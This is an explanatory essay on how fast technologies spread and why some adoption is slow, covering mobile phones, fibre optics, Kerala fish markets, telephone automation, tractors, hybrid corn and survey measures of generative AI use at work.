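One mast serves everyone within range, so its cost per person depends on how many people live there. If a mast costs $150,000 and reaches 10 kilometres in every direction, it covers 314 square kilometres. With 50 people per square kilometre, it would serve about 15,700 people at less than $10 each. A wire costing $500 per household would cost $100 per person in households of five. With only two people per square kilometre, the mast would cost about $240 per person, which is why operators left remote areas until last.

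Masts also need electricity and a link to the rest of the network. Where there was no power grid, operators ran the masts on diesel generators, and people without electricity at home paid shops to charge their phones.

The world passed a billion fixed telephone lines in 2001, 125 years after the invention of the telephone. It passed a billion mobile subscriptions in 2002, 23 years after the first commercial cellular network opened in Japan. A billion was about 16 per cent of the world's population in both years, so population growth does not distort the comparison.

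### Cheaper phones, prepaid credit and competition

Motorola's first handheld mobile phone cost $3,995 in 1983. By the late 1990s a handset cost around $100 in India. The average American mobile bill fell from about $97 a month in 1987 to $45 in 2000, according to CTIA. In India, the price of a call fell from about 16 rupees a minute in 1995 to around 1 rupee in 2009. The number of Indian subscribers rose from about 1 million in 1999 to more than 390 million in 2009. Lower prices brought in more users, but more users also spread the cost of the masts, which allowed lower prices, so it is not possible to tell from these figures how much of the growth was due to prices.

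Prepaid billing, which a Portuguese operator introduced in 1995, brought mobile phones to people whom operators would have turned down for a contract. Customers bought credit in advance, so the operator did not need to check whether they could pay a bill. They could spend $2 one month and nothing the next. In most countries the caller paid for the call, so people could still receive calls when their credit ran out. By the mid-2000s, about nine in ten mobile subscriptions in Africa were prepaid.

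Governments decided when operators could start and how many could compete. Gruber and Verboven (2001), in *The Evolution of Markets under Entry and Standards Regulation*, found countries that started late caught up only slowly, partly because governments had delayed the first licences. They also found that allowing competition greatly sped up adoption at first but had little effect later. Existing operators often acted before a rival arrived, which suggests they wanted to sign up customers who would then find it hard to switch.

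Gruber and Verboven found that a single national standard considerably speeded the spread of the older analogue phones. *Entry, standards and competition*, by Heli Koski and Tobias Kretschmer, found that standardisation also brought an earlier start and faster adoption for 2G, the first digital generation. However, operators sharing a standard competed less fiercely on price than operators with rival standards.

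Mobile phones had strong network effects, but they were useful from the start because the first users could call hundreds of millions of landlines. The first people to buy fax machines, by contrast, had almost nobody to send a fax to. In the earlier tipping-point model, landlines raised the part of the gain that did not depend on other people having a mobile phone. Links between operators had the same effect, since customers of a new company could call customers of the old one.

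Daniel Björkegren measured the network effect in Rwanda with call records from nearly all the country's mobile users over four and a half years. In *The Adoption of Network Goods* (2019), he inferred the value of owning a phone from the calls each person later made to each contact. He estimated that a government requirement to cover rural areas lowered the operator's profits but raised the total benefit to the country. An operator that builds a rural mast cannot collect all the value that people elsewhere get from being able to call the villagers.

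### The fibre left over from the dot-com boom

In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies laid far more long-distance fibre-optic cable than anyone needed. Many investors believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, but Andrew Odlyzko and Kerry Coffman of AT&T estimated that it was doubling about once a year. Over three years, traffic that doubles every 100 days grows nearly 2,000-fold, while traffic that doubles every year grows 8-fold. A company that planned for the faster rate would have built about 250 times the capacity it needed. Engineers had also learned to send many colours of light down one fibre at once, which multiplied the capacity of cables already in the ground.

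By widely cited estimates, companies were using less than 5 per cent of American long-distance fibre when the boom ended. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide network, listed assets of $22.4 billion when it went bankrupt in January 2002. A Singaporean company later bought 61.5 per cent of it for $250 million, a price that valued the whole company at less than 2 per cent of those assets.

The fibre-optic cables remained usable after their owners failed, and the new owners could sell capacity cheaply because they had not paid the full cost of laying them. That helped companies such as YouTube, which started in 2005, to send video over long distances at low cost. However, companies had built too many cables between cities and under oceans and too few connections to homes, so home broadband did not reach 40 per cent of American adults until 2006.

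### WIPO's estimates of how intensively countries use technologies

Fast arrival doesn't guarantee heavy use, and WIPO's economists estimated the two separately with the equation described earlier. To measure intensity of use, Fink and colleagues took the level of each country's curve, removed the part due to late arrival and the general growth trend, and compared the result with the average for advanced economies. A country scores lower if it uses less electricity than advanced economies did at the same stage, after adjusting for income, but not merely because it got electricity thirty years late.

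Across all technologies, developing economies average −0.85 on a logarithmic scale, or about 43 per cent of the advanced level. In *How Intensively Are New Technologies Used?*, Menéndez, Fink and Raffo (2026) present a smaller gap, with an average of −0.62, or 53 per cent. Their figure covers all 1,275 pairs of countries and technologies, including 347 from advanced economies, whose average is zero by construction. The −0.85 is the average for the other 928 pairs.

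The estimates for telephones differ greatly by type:

| Technology | What the data count | Average intensity, advanced economies = 100 | Range for the middle 80 per cent of countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landline telephone | Telephones | 28 | 7 to 95 |
| Mobile phone | Phone users | 43 | 12 to 105 |
| 2G | People within reach of a signal | 110 | 90 to 134 |
| 3G | People within reach of a signal | 98 | 62 to 146 |
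| 4G | People within reach of a signal | 135 | 76 to 297 |

Menéndez and colleagues call the last three rows a dramatic reversal and evidence that developing countries skipped landlines and used mobile technology more intensively than rich ones. Their most vivid example is M-Pesa. The landline row supports the claim that these countries skipped landlines, but the last three rows measure coverage, not use. The average falls to 43 per cent when phone users are counted instead.

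The 4G figure of 135 per cent must exceed 100 because of the model's adjustments for income and date of arrival. Developing countries cannot be covering a larger share of their people, because almost everyone in advanced economies already lives within reach of a 4G signal. For a new technology, the adjustments are sensitive to small errors. With c set to 1 in the earlier equation, moving a country's arrival date one year later raises its estimated intensity by 25 per cent in the fifth year after arrival, but by less than 2 per cent in the sixtieth.

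The comparison also includes few estimates from advanced economies. After Fink and colleagues discarded unreliable estimates, 98 remained for the three mobile generations, and only 15 of those came from advanced economies. Their finding that developing countries are catching up in technologies invented since 1990 rests on the same three generations. According to WIPO's chapter itself, some of this catching up may reflect the low cost of newer technologies and the ease of extending them to new markets. Although the estimates are good evidence that masts went up quickly in poor countries, they are weak evidence that people there use mobile services more than people in rich countries do.

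### Sardine prices in Kerala

In northern Kerala, on India's south-west coast, mobile phones had a measurable economic effect within weeks. For *The Digital Provide* (2007), Jensen surveyed 300 sardine-fishing units, usually single boats, at 15 beach markets every Tuesday from September 1996 to May 2001. Before phones arrived, fishermen at sea could not learn prices at other markets, and the markets closed too early for them to visit more than one a day. On 14 January 1997, eleven boats at Badagara found no buyers and dumped their fish. At the two neighbouring markets, both within 15 kilometres, 27 buyers were about to leave without fish, and the price was nearly 10 rupees a kilogram.

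Phone companies started service in three stages, beginning with the largest city. Each mast's signal reached about 25 kilometres, covering much of the fishing ground. Between 60 and 75 per cent of boats eventually had a phone, when fewer than 5 per cent of the general population did. Fishermen called buyers in several markets and agreed a price before landing. About a third of boats then sold outside their home market on any given day, up from almost none.

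The staggered start let Jensen compare regions that had phones with regions that did not yet have them. This table shows the average gap between the dearest and cheapest of the five markets in each region, in rupees per kilogram:

| Region and start of service | Before any phones | First region has phones | First two regions have phones | All three have phones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, January 1997 | 7.60 | 1.86 | 1.32 | 1.22 |
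| Second, July 1998 | 8.19 | 7.30 | 1.79 | 1.57 |
| Third, May 2000 | 8.24 | 7.27 | 7.60 | 2.56 |

When phones reached the first region, its gap fell by 5.74 rupees. Over the same period, the gap in the second region, which still had no phones, fell by only 0.89 rupees. The difference, about 4.8 rupees, is the estimated effect of phones. The gap dropped just as sharply in the second and third regions when phones reached them, and the boats' total catch did not change. Another cause could explain these drops only if it reached each region at the same time as phones.

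Waste, measured as the share of boats that sold nothing, fell from between 5 and 8 per cent to zero. Average daily profits rose by 133 rupees, or 8 to 9 per cent. Boats with phones gained 184 rupees a day, and those without gained 97 because they no longer competed with every other local boat when the catch was large. A handset cost about 5,000 rupees, which the gain covered in less than two months. Adoption paused in the first region, where early users had to sign long-term contracts, which fits the argument that flexible payment speeds adoption.

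Consumers paid about 4 per cent less for sardines, which saved each person about 4 rupees a month, or 0.6 per cent of average spending. The effect was fast and lasting, but it was small for most households and could not be repeated, because the waste had already been eliminated.

Steyn (2016) argues in *A Critique of the Claims about Mobile Phones and Kerala Fisherman* that Jensen's result has become a legend among people who promote technology in poor countries. He objects that Jensen compared prices only between 7:30 and 8:00 a.m., while his own fieldwork found some markets still selling at 11:00 or later. This objection does little to weaken the main finding. Steyn visited in 2014, on both the north and south coasts, whereas Jensen reports that most beach markets closed by 8:00 during his survey. Jensen also repeated the comparison using the largest price differences at any time of day,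 and the effect was only slightly smaller. Steyn has a stronger objection to the use of one stretch of coast as evidence about mobile phones everywhere.

Srinivasan and Burrell (2015), in *On the Importance of Price Information to Fishers and to Economists*, better explain why the result may not hold elsewhere. They spent three months in the region in 2012 and conducted 80 interviews. They accept that phones made the markets more efficient, but found that earlier changes had left the fishermen free to sell where they liked. The government and fishermen's societies had helped to pay for boats and organised auctions, which weakened the hold of the buyers who had dominated the trade. A fisherman who owes money to one buyer, and must sell to him in return, gains little from knowing the price elsewhere. The phones' effect therefore depended on these institutions as well as on existing boats, markets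 and buyers.

Because fish spoil within a day, Jensen expects the largest gains elsewhere to be for other perishable goods, such as milk, fruit and vegetables. He also notes that later improvements to Kerala's roads led wholesalers to move more fish between markets by land, which reduced the role of boats.

### Computers and productivity

Computers took far longer to have a measurable effect than phones did in Kerala, partly because businesses had so few of them. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel estimated in 1994 that computer hardware was only about 2 per cent of American business capital. If hardware earned 1 per cent of national income and its quantity grew by 20 per cent a year, it would add 0.2 percentage points to annual growth. Crafts's larger estimate for the years before 1990 also counts software, communications equipment and gains in the industries that made them.

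Firms also needed time to change how they worked. In *Computing Productivity* (2003), Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt followed 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994. Over one year, a firm's investment in computers raised output by about as much as its cost would predict. Over five to seven years, the effect was up to five times as large. They attribute the difference to the reorganisation and training that came with the computers. Electric motors similarly raised productivity more once owners rebuilt their factories.

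Growth in American output per hour then rose and fell, according to Syverson's *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017):

| Period | Average growth in output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| 1974–1994 | 1.5% |
| 1995–2004 | 2.8% |
| 2005–2015 | 1.3% |

Oliner and Sichel credited information technology with about two-thirds of the acceleration in US productivity growth in the late 1990s. Part of that contribution came from using computers and part from making them, since chips were improving unusually fast.

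The slowdown is harder to reconcile with the idea that fast adoption brings fast growth. Broadband and smartphones spread to most American adults during the weakest of the three periods. If growth had stayed at 2.8 per cent, output per hour in 2015 would have been nearly 18 per cent higher than it was.

One explanation for the US productivity slowdown is that the statistics miss the value of free services such as search engines and online maps. Syverson tested this and found that existing estimates of what people gain from the internet fall far short of the missing output. The slowdown also occurred in many other rich countries, and it was no larger in countries where people used digital technology more.

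The economist John Fernald found that the slowdown started before the recession of 2007–09 and was concentrated in industries that make information technology or use it heavily, which suggests that a one-off gain had ended. Retailers and wholesalers, for example, could grow quickly while they reorganised their stock control around computers. Once most had finished, growth fell back, though they kept the higher level of output. Smartphones changed how people spent their free time more than how firms produced things, so fewer firms had a reason to reorganise around them.

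## Other causes of slow adoption: incentives, old equipment and approval rules

Factories had to rebuild for electricity and farms had to wait for power lines, but technologies that need neither can also spread slowly. *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* (Manuelli and Seshadri, 2014) cites a study of 265 innovations, most of which took 15 to 30 years to go from 10 to 90 per cent of their eventual users. The delay can come from how firms pay their workers, how closely one job connects with others, what the old method still costs, or how long a product takes to win approval.

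### A free cutting die in Sialkot

Sialkot, in Pakistan, makes about 30 million footballs a year. Most have 20 hexagonal and 12 pentagonal panels, which cutters stamp out of sheets of artificial leather with a metal die and a press. Hexagons fit together and waste about 8 per cent of the sheet, but pentagons leave gaps and waste 20 to 24 per cent. Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues designed a die that packs the pentagons more closely, after one of them noticed a different cutting pattern in an online video of a Chinese factory (*Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, 2017). The new die yields about 272 pentagons a sheet instead of about 250, which lowers the cost of a ball by about 1 per cent in an industry with profit margins of about 8 per cent.

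In May 2012 the researchers gave the die to 35 firms, $300 in cash to 18 others and nothing to 79. After 15 months, only five of the 35 had made more than 1,000 balls with it. Expense can't explain this, because the median firm with a free die would have recovered its other costs, such as new printing screens, in 22 days. American and British firms commonly accept waits of one to four years to recover an investment. The die also worked, since one of the largest firms in the city, which had received nothing, bought 40 of them.

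Asked why they had not used the die, firms most often cited resistance from employees. More than 90 per cent of firms paid their cutters by the piece, and the new die slowed cutters down, at least at first. Suppose a cutter earns 1.5 rupees a ball and spends a third of his time on pentagons. If the new die doubles the time he spends on them, each ball takes a third longer and his hourly earnings fall by a quarter. The owner saves about 2 rupees on a cheap ball that costs 211 rupees to make. Paying the cutter another half a rupee a ball would restore his earnings and leave the owner about 1.5 rupees better off. Most owners did not change the rate, and some cutters misled them about the value of the die. The large firm that bought 40 dies paid its cutters a monthly salary and a bonus.

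The researchers tested this explanation in September 2013 on the 31 firms from the first group that were still in business. They reminded every firm about the die. In about half the firms, they also explained the pay problem to the owner and offered one cutter $150 and one printer $120, roughly a month's earnings, for showing the owner they could use it. Each half included 13 firms that had not yet adopted the die. Within six months, five of the 13 firms with the bonus offer had adopted it, and none of the 13 without the offer had. If the offer had made no difference and the same five firms would have adopted the die anyway, there was only about a 2 per cent chance that all five would have been in the bonus group.

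The experiment was small, and it cannot separate the effect of the bonuses from that of the explanation, which the other owners did not hear. But owners could easily have paid the bonuses themselves, since the median firm stood to save about $413 a month. Atkin and colleagues suggest that owners either had not thought of changing how they paid cutters or found it more trouble than it was worth, but their evidence does not show which. Most accounts of workers resisting machines involve fear of losing jobs, which the cutters had no reason to feel because cutting with the new die took slightly more labour.

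### AT&T's telephone operators

Almon Strowger invented a switch in 1889 that connected telephone calls without an operator, but AT&T, which ran most of the American network, did not finish replacing manual exchanges until 1978. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) examines why it took so long.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1889 | Strowger invents the automatic switch |
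| Early 1900s | AT&T tests automatic equipment and finds no real saving |
| 1917 | AT&T advises its local companies to use it in large cities |
| 1919 | AT&T's first dial service opens in Norfolk, Virginia |
| 1930 | Dial reaches 32 per cent of AT&T's system |
| 1940 | Dial reaches 60 per cent |
| 1978 | The last manual exchange closes, on Santa Catalina Island in California |

AT&T had good reason to automate. A network with Q customers has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections, so a city with 45,000 customers has more than a billion. By the 1920s operators made up over half of AT&T's workforce, and according to one 1930 forecast, the company would soon need most of the young women in American cities. AT&T also had plenty of capital and made its own equipment.

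Operators were hard to replace because they did much more than connect calls. They also timed calls, wrote billing tickets, helped customers find numbers and dealt with emergencies. To do without them, AT&T needed new handsets, new directories, sometimes new buildings, and approval from regulators for new prices. Customers had always asked for an exchange by name and then given a four-digit number. They could not enter a name on a dial that had only numbers, so AT&T put letters beside the digits to let them dial the start of the exchange's name.

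Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to show why a firm in this position may change nothing for years. Each activity in the firm involves a task of its own and a task common to all of them, in this case connecting calls. The cost of the activity is

cost = 1 − (α/2) × (tasks done by machine) − β (only if both tasks use the same method)

Here α is the saving from automating both tasks, and β is the benefit of using one method throughout. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.15, the cost is 0.85 when people do both tasks, 0.90 when a machine does one of them and 0.65 when machines do both. Automating only the switching would raise costs by 6 per cent, while automating both tasks would cut them by 24 per cent. Automating one task raises costs whenever β is greater than α/2. To cut costs, the firm then has to buy all the machines at once, which pays only if they are good enough or the market is large enough.

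Nobody has measured α or β for AT&T, so the model only illustrates the argument. Census records give the argument some direct support, because they show that automation changed work well beyond the operators' jobs. After a city changed to dial, its telephone companies employed nearly 50 per cent fewer operators but more clerks, mechanics and electrical engineers.

These obstacles help to explain why adoption was slow in the thirty years before 1919, but not in the sixty years after. By 1940 dial service had reached 98 per cent of the 50 largest cities in the study and 7 per cent of those outside the largest 500. Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the gap to the cost of manual switching, which they assume rises with the number of possible connections. A city with 100 times as many customers as a small town has about 10,000 times as many possible connections, so replacing manual switching there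 saves far more.

That assumption probably exaggerates the difference. Between 1902 and 1937 the number of American telephones rose about tenfold but the number of calls only about sixfold. Some independent companies had also installed Strowger's automatic switches early in small rural exchanges, where it was hard to provide operators around the clock, so small size alone did not rule them out. The working switchboards that AT&T's small towns already had may have mattered as much as the towns' size.

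Like AT&T, Britain and Australia took decades to automate their telephone exchanges. Both countries opened their first automatic exchange in 1912, but Britain closed its last manual one in 1976 and Australia in 1991. State postal services ran the telephones in both countries, so American regulation cannot be the main cause of the delay. But none of the three systems faced much competition, so the comparison cannot show whether competition would have sped up the change.

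In most cities the switch to dial happened all at once, and many operators' jobs disappeared with it. Feigenbaum and Gross, in *Answering the Call of Automation*, found that young women who entered the labour market later were as likely to have a job as those before them. They moved into clerical work and lower-skilled service jobs, some of which were new kinds of work. Ten years later, women who were already operators at the time of the switch were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations or to have stopped working. On the docks, by contrast, agreements protected the men who already had jobs, and their sons had to look elsewhere.

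### Tractors, horses and farm wages

AT&T wanted automatic switches before it could use them well. American farmers had a simpler choice, between horses and tractors, but they still took some forty years to change over. The number of horses and mules on farms fell from more than 26 million in 1920 to about 3 million in 1960. The number of tractors rose slowly at first and much faster after 1940, although the average tractor's real price was about the same in the 1920s as in the 1940s and 1950s. Many economists concluded that farmers had been too slow. The historian Sally Clarke estimated that in 1929 only half of the Corn Belt farmers who should have owned a tractor had one.

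Manuelli and Seshadri argue that farmers were right to wait before buying tractors. Horses needed more labour than tractors, so which was cheaper depended on wages. Suppose a season's fieldwork takes 100 hours with horses, which cost $30 to keep, and 40 hours with a tractor, which costs $60 to own and run. The tractor is cheaper only if wages are above 50 cents an hour. If a later tractor does the same work in 40 hours for $45, it is cheaper at any wage above 25 cents.

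| Hourly wage | Cost with horses | Cost with the early tractor | Cost with the better tractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.25 | $55 | $70 | $55 |
| $0.40 | $70 | $76 | $61 |
| $0.50 | $80 | $80 | $65 |
| $0.80 | $110 | $92 | $77 |

The early tractor is profitable only when the wage is above $0.50, and the better one is profitable above $0.25. Real farm wages barely changed between 1910 and 1930, fell by half by 1934, and doubled between 1940 and 1950. The quality of the average tractor more than doubled between 1920 and 1955, by the researchers' estimate, while its real price rose only modestly, so comparing prices without allowing for wages or quality would miss most of what changed.

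The researchers put these figures into a standard model in which farmers choose the cheapest mix of land, labour, horses and tractors and can rent any of them. Farmers in the model don't have to learn anything, borrow, or buy a whole tractor for a small farm. The model closely matched the actual number of tractors from 1910 to 1960. When they held wages at their 1910 level, it gave about 30 per cent too few tractors in the late 1950s. Holding tractor quality at its 1910 level left a much larger shortfall.

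The model's close fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers chose some of its parameters to match the tractor figures for 1910 and 1960 and estimated others from prices and quantities in the same period. They did not fit the model to farm employment or land prices, and its results for these were moderately close, with correlations of 0.73 and 0.67. The model also predicted that farmers would give up horses faster after 1940 than they did. It takes the improvement of tractors as given, so even if farmers had no reason to buy sooner, manufacturers may have faced obstacles that slowed the improvement.

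*Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* finds that tractors spread rapidly in the few uses that suited the first models, and more widely only once more versatile machines were available. Early tractors could plough and pull harvesters but could not easily work between rows of growing corn. No tractor suited to that work was in common use in 1920, so corn farmers were not slow to adopt one. A single index of tractor quality does not show these differences between uses.

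Old equipment can also delay a new technology by becoming cheaper. As tractors spread, the price of horses fell, which made keeping them more attractive. Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode estimated that this delayed tractors somewhat. In Manuelli and Seshadri's model it made hardly any difference, because the price of the animal was a small part of the cost of working with horses.

### Where hybrid corn paid

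Hybrid corn spread much faster than the tractor, taking 4 to 12 years, depending on the state, to go from 10 to 90 per cent adoption. Farmers could plant it with their existing equipment and try it on a small part of their land. Griliches traced the differences between states to the profits of both farmers and seed companies.

Regions adopted hybrid corn at different times partly because suitable seed became available at different times. A hybrid bred for Iowa did not necessarily grow well in Alabama, so breeders had to develop new ones for each area. Farmers in parts of Iowa and northern Illinois planted a tenth of their corn land with hybrids by 1936, but those in parts of Alabama and Georgia did not do so until after 1948. Seed companies went first to places where farmers bought a lot of seed. Hybrids also spread east and west more quickly than north and south, because places at the same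 latitude have growing seasons of similar length. In the South, public research stations produced few useful hybrids before the mid-1940s, so farmers who seemed slow to adopt them often had none worth planting.

Once seed was on sale, the speed of adoption depended on yields and corn acreages, because both greatly affected a farmer's gain. A 15 per cent increase adds 7.5 bushels to an acre that yields 50 but only 3 to an acre that yields 20. That comes to 450 bushels a year on a farm with 60 acres of the better land, but only 30 on a farm with 10 acres of the poorer land, which is a small reward for the risk of planting an unfamiliar seed. A farmer also needs fewer seasons to notice a large increase in yield than a small one.

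This evidence cannot fully separate the effect of low profits from the effect of poverty. Sociologists had explained late adoption by farmers' education, personality and income, but Griliches found that measures of living standards did not help explain differences between states. He conceded, however, that poor people and poor corn land were usually found in the same places in the United States. His best counterexample was the western edge of the Corn Belt, where farmers were not especially poor but adoption was slow because yields were low and unreliable.

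### Approval, adaptation and the first 1 per cent

Genetically modified crops need the same local adaptation as hybrid corn, and they also need a regulator's permission. According to WIPO's 2026 report, they take an average of about 16.5 years to go from discovery to approval. Modified cotton then took about ten years to reach 80 per cent of cotton land in the United States and five in South Africa, which was faster partly because its approval process was simpler.

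The wait for approval delayed modified cotton more than farmers did. If the cotton started from 1 per cent of the land, reaching 80 per cent in ten years implies a speed b of about 0.6 on the logistic curve, and reaching it in five years implies 1.2. The rise from 10 to 90 per cent takes about seven years at the first speed and under four at the second, which is as fast as hybrid corn. Adding the average approval wait of 16.5 years to the farmers' ten gives 26.5 years from discovery to 80 per cent of American cotton land. Halving the farmers' ten years would shorten the total by only about a fifth.

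The 16.5 years include the time scientists spent turning a discovery into a crop that works in the field, so regulators are not responsible for all of the delay. South Africa's lead is also weak evidence about the effect of approval rules, because its growers could use traits that companies had already developed for American cotton, and the country has far fewer growers to persuade.

Energy technologies usually take decades to reach 1 per cent of their market. WIPO reports that nuclear power reached that share within 20 years in France, while solar panels took more than half a century. Direct reduced iron, a way of making iron without a blast furnace, took six decades. WIPO attributes the differences to the size and cost of each plant, the infrastructure it needs and the rules it must meet.

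Growth at a steady rate also takes a long time to become visible. A technology that supplies 0.001 per cent of a market and grows by 35 per cent a year takes 23 years to reach 1 per cent, if the market stays the same size. It then takes less than eight more years to reach 10 per cent. So a long wait for the first 1 per cent does not mean that the rest will be slow.

Changing costs affect the adoption of energy technologies too. Manuelli and Seshadri point out that nuclear power supplied less than 4 per cent of American electricity in 1971 and about 20 per cent by 1990, and they attribute the growth to rising oil prices. The timing fits this explanation poorly, because reactors take many years to build and utilities had ordered almost all the American reactors they eventually finished before oil prices jumped at the end of 1973. Higher oil prices may have made utilities keener to finish the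 reactors, but they cannot explain the orders.

### Which delays a better technology shortens

When adoption is slow because buyers are comparing costs, as with the tractor, a better or cheaper machine speeds it up directly. In the example, cutting the tractor's cost from $60 to $45 halves the wage at which it becomes worth using. Higher-yielding hybrids would also have spread faster on poor corn land, though someone would still have had to breed them for each area.

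Better switches made more exchanges worth converting, but AT&T still had to teach customers to dial and rewrite its billing system, however good the switch was. A cheaper switch mainly gave the company a reason to start that work.

A larger saving might have changed little in Sialkot, because the new die already paid for itself within weeks and owners still ignored it. A die as quick to use as the old one would have removed the cutters' objection, even if it saved the owner less. Changing the cutters' pay also increased adoption, without any improvement to the die.

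Improving a technology shortens delays from approval rules less than delays from incentives or old equipment. A modified crop with twice the benefit of a mediocre one must go through the same trials unless the government simplifies its rules. The greater benefit may persuade the government to do that, and farmers will plant the crop sooner once they can buy it.

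## How fast AI has spread, measured the same way

Generative AI, software that produces text, images or computer code on request, met few of these obstacles at first. It needed no regulator's approval, and people could use it on phones and computers they already owned, so it spread quickly. But most firms still use it lightly or not at all, and economists have found little effect on jobs or output.

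### People and workers

In February 2026, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults and found that about half used chatbots and about a quarter did so every day (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). Pew's earlier surveys asked only people who had heard of chatbots, and asked whether they had ever used one, so the growth since 2024 is hard to measure exactly.

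Pew also found that about 5 per cent of non-users thought it highly likely that they would use a chatbot within a year, and 16 per cent thought it somewhat likely. If only those people started, the share of users would rise from about 50 to about 60 per cent. Stated plans are a poor guide to how high use will eventually go, but the most common major reason for not using chatbots was lack of interest, which a cheaper or simpler product may not change.

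The best series on workers comes from a quarterly survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, Bick, Blandin and Deming report that the share of employed adults who use generative AI in their jobs rose from 33 per cent in the third quarter of 2024 to 45 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. Almost all the growth came after the start of 2025, at about 2.5 percentage points a quarter. Bick and colleagues found that 72 per cent of managers used it in their jobs, and that 62 per cent of all adults under 65 used it at work or elsewhere. Their figures are higher than Pew's because their survey leaves out older people, three-quarters of whom never use chatbots.

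Pew found that 38 per cent of employed adults used chatbots for work tasks in February 2026. Gallup's figure for workers in the second quarter was 52 per cent, according to Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026).

### Three wordings of one question about firms

The Census Bureau surveys about 200,000 American businesses every two weeks and has asked about AI since September 2023. The question first asked whether the business had used AI "in producing goods or services", which could exclude a factory that used AI only for office emails. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about use in any business function. In October 2026, following an executive order, it replaced "Artificial Intelligence" in the question with "Super Intelligence or SI" (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*).

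| Wording | First result | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| AI in producing goods or services | 3.7%, September 2023 | about 10%, October 2025 |
| AI in any business function | 17.3%, November 2025 | 24.6%, early October 2026 |
| "Super Intelligence" in any business function | 24.2%, mid-October 2026 | 25.0%, 1 November 2026 |

The figures since November 2025 come from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's page that reproduces the Census data. AI use rose 2.7-fold under the first wording and 1.4-fold under the second, a combined rise of 3.8-fold excluding the jump between them. The third wording made little difference. Reading the table as a single series would include the jump and give a rise of nearly sevenfold in three years.

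The broader question raised the reported rate of AI use most in industries that make things. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, Allen (2026) calculates that the rate rose by 159 per cent in manufacturing and 47 per cent in professional services. This is consistent with manufacturers using AI more in their offices than on their production lines.

Allen also compares three surveys from the end of 2025 and attributes most of the difference in their results to what each one counts. The Census Bureau found that 18 per cent of firms used AI, Bick and colleagues found that 41 per cent of workers did, and a survey of executives implied that 78 per cent of workers had an employer that did. Firms with at least 250 employees use AI more than small firms do, and they employ 56 per cent of American workers although they make up only 0.9 per cent of firms.

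Weighting firms by size explains less of the gap between the Census figure and the executives' figure than Allen suggests. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of firms using AI in the Census data rises from 18 to 32 per cent when each firm is weighted by its workforce. That closes only 14 of the 60 points. The rest must come from the wording of the questions, who answers them, or who agrees to take part. Only about one business in ten responded to the Census questions, and Allen notes that executives may now feel pressure to report that their firms use AI.

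Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* reports that 46.6 per cent of businesses in its payment records pay for AI. Ramp sells company cards and spending software, and its customers are probably quicker than most firms to buy new tools.

### Counting from GPT-2 or from ChatGPT

Esposito and Zhang date AI in the same three stages as electricity and the computer. The breakthrough is AlexNet, an image-recognition program from November 2012. The first usable product is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019, and the mass standard is ChatGPT, from November 2022. Both work at micro1, an AI staffing company with an interest in the view that AI creates work, so their figures need checking. Their figures for workers, 33 and 45 per cent, match Bick and colleagues' tracker, and their figure for firms, 24 per cent, matches the Census results. Their range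 for use at home, 39 to 45 per cent of adults, is out of date, as Bick and colleagues put use outside work at 55 per cent in the second quarter of 2026.

The internet had reached 42 per cent of American workers in 2001. The next table shows how long each technology took to reach that level, counted from different starting points. The dates come from Esposito and Zhang, except the internet's early date of 1983, which comes from Fink and colleagues. The computer reached 42 per cent in about 1991 and generative AI at about the start of 2026, both estimated by interpolating between surveys.

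| Technology | From the earliest date | From the first usable product | From the mass standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | 20 years (1971) | 14 years (1977) | 10 years (1981) |
| Internet | 18 years (1983) | 6 years (1995) | no date |
| Generative AI | 13 years (2012) | 7 years (2019) | 3 years (2022) |

AI spread at work about as fast as the internet if the count starts at GPT-2, and twice as fast if it starts at ChatGPT. Appel and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, write that the internet took about five years to reach adoption levels that AI reached in two. Their claim and Esposito and Zhang's rest on similar data and differ mostly because they use different starting dates.

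ChatGPT is a better match than GPT-2 for the internet of 1995 because ordinary customers could use it, as they could Pearl Street's electric light. Few office workers could have done anything useful with GPT-2, which produced unreliable text and had no simple program for the public. GPT-3, which OpenAI sold to software developers in 2020, is a middle choice that would put AI's time at between five and six years, close to the internet's six.

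Measuring the pace between two surveys avoids having to choose a start date for each technology. Use of generative AI at work rose by 6.8 percentage points a year between mid-2024 and mid-2026. Internet use at work rose by 6.5 points a year between 1997 and 2001, and computer use by 2.3 points a year between 1984 and 1993. AI has recently spread at about the same pace as the internet did, and about three times as fast as computers did. Its lead over the internet comes from the period before the tracker began, when use grew from almost no workers to a third of them in less than two years. The devices and connections were already in place, which probably mattered more over such a short period than anything about the software.

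AI's spread looks even faster when compared with that of household goods. Epoch AI extended the trend in technology adoption by American households and expected a technology launched in 2022 to take about 8 years to reach 10 per cent of households and 10.5 years to reach 30 per cent. It estimates that ChatGPT had weekly users equal to 10 per cent of Americans in just under two years and 30 per cent about six months later. But the trend is based on goods such as refrigerators, which households had to buy and install, while most ChatGPT users paid nothing.

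### Hours, tasks and payments

Many workers who use AI use it only a little. According to Allen, 41 per cent of workers used generative AI in their jobs in November 2025, but only 12 per cent had used it every day of the previous week. Gallup put daily use at 15 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than two-thirds used AI regularly, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

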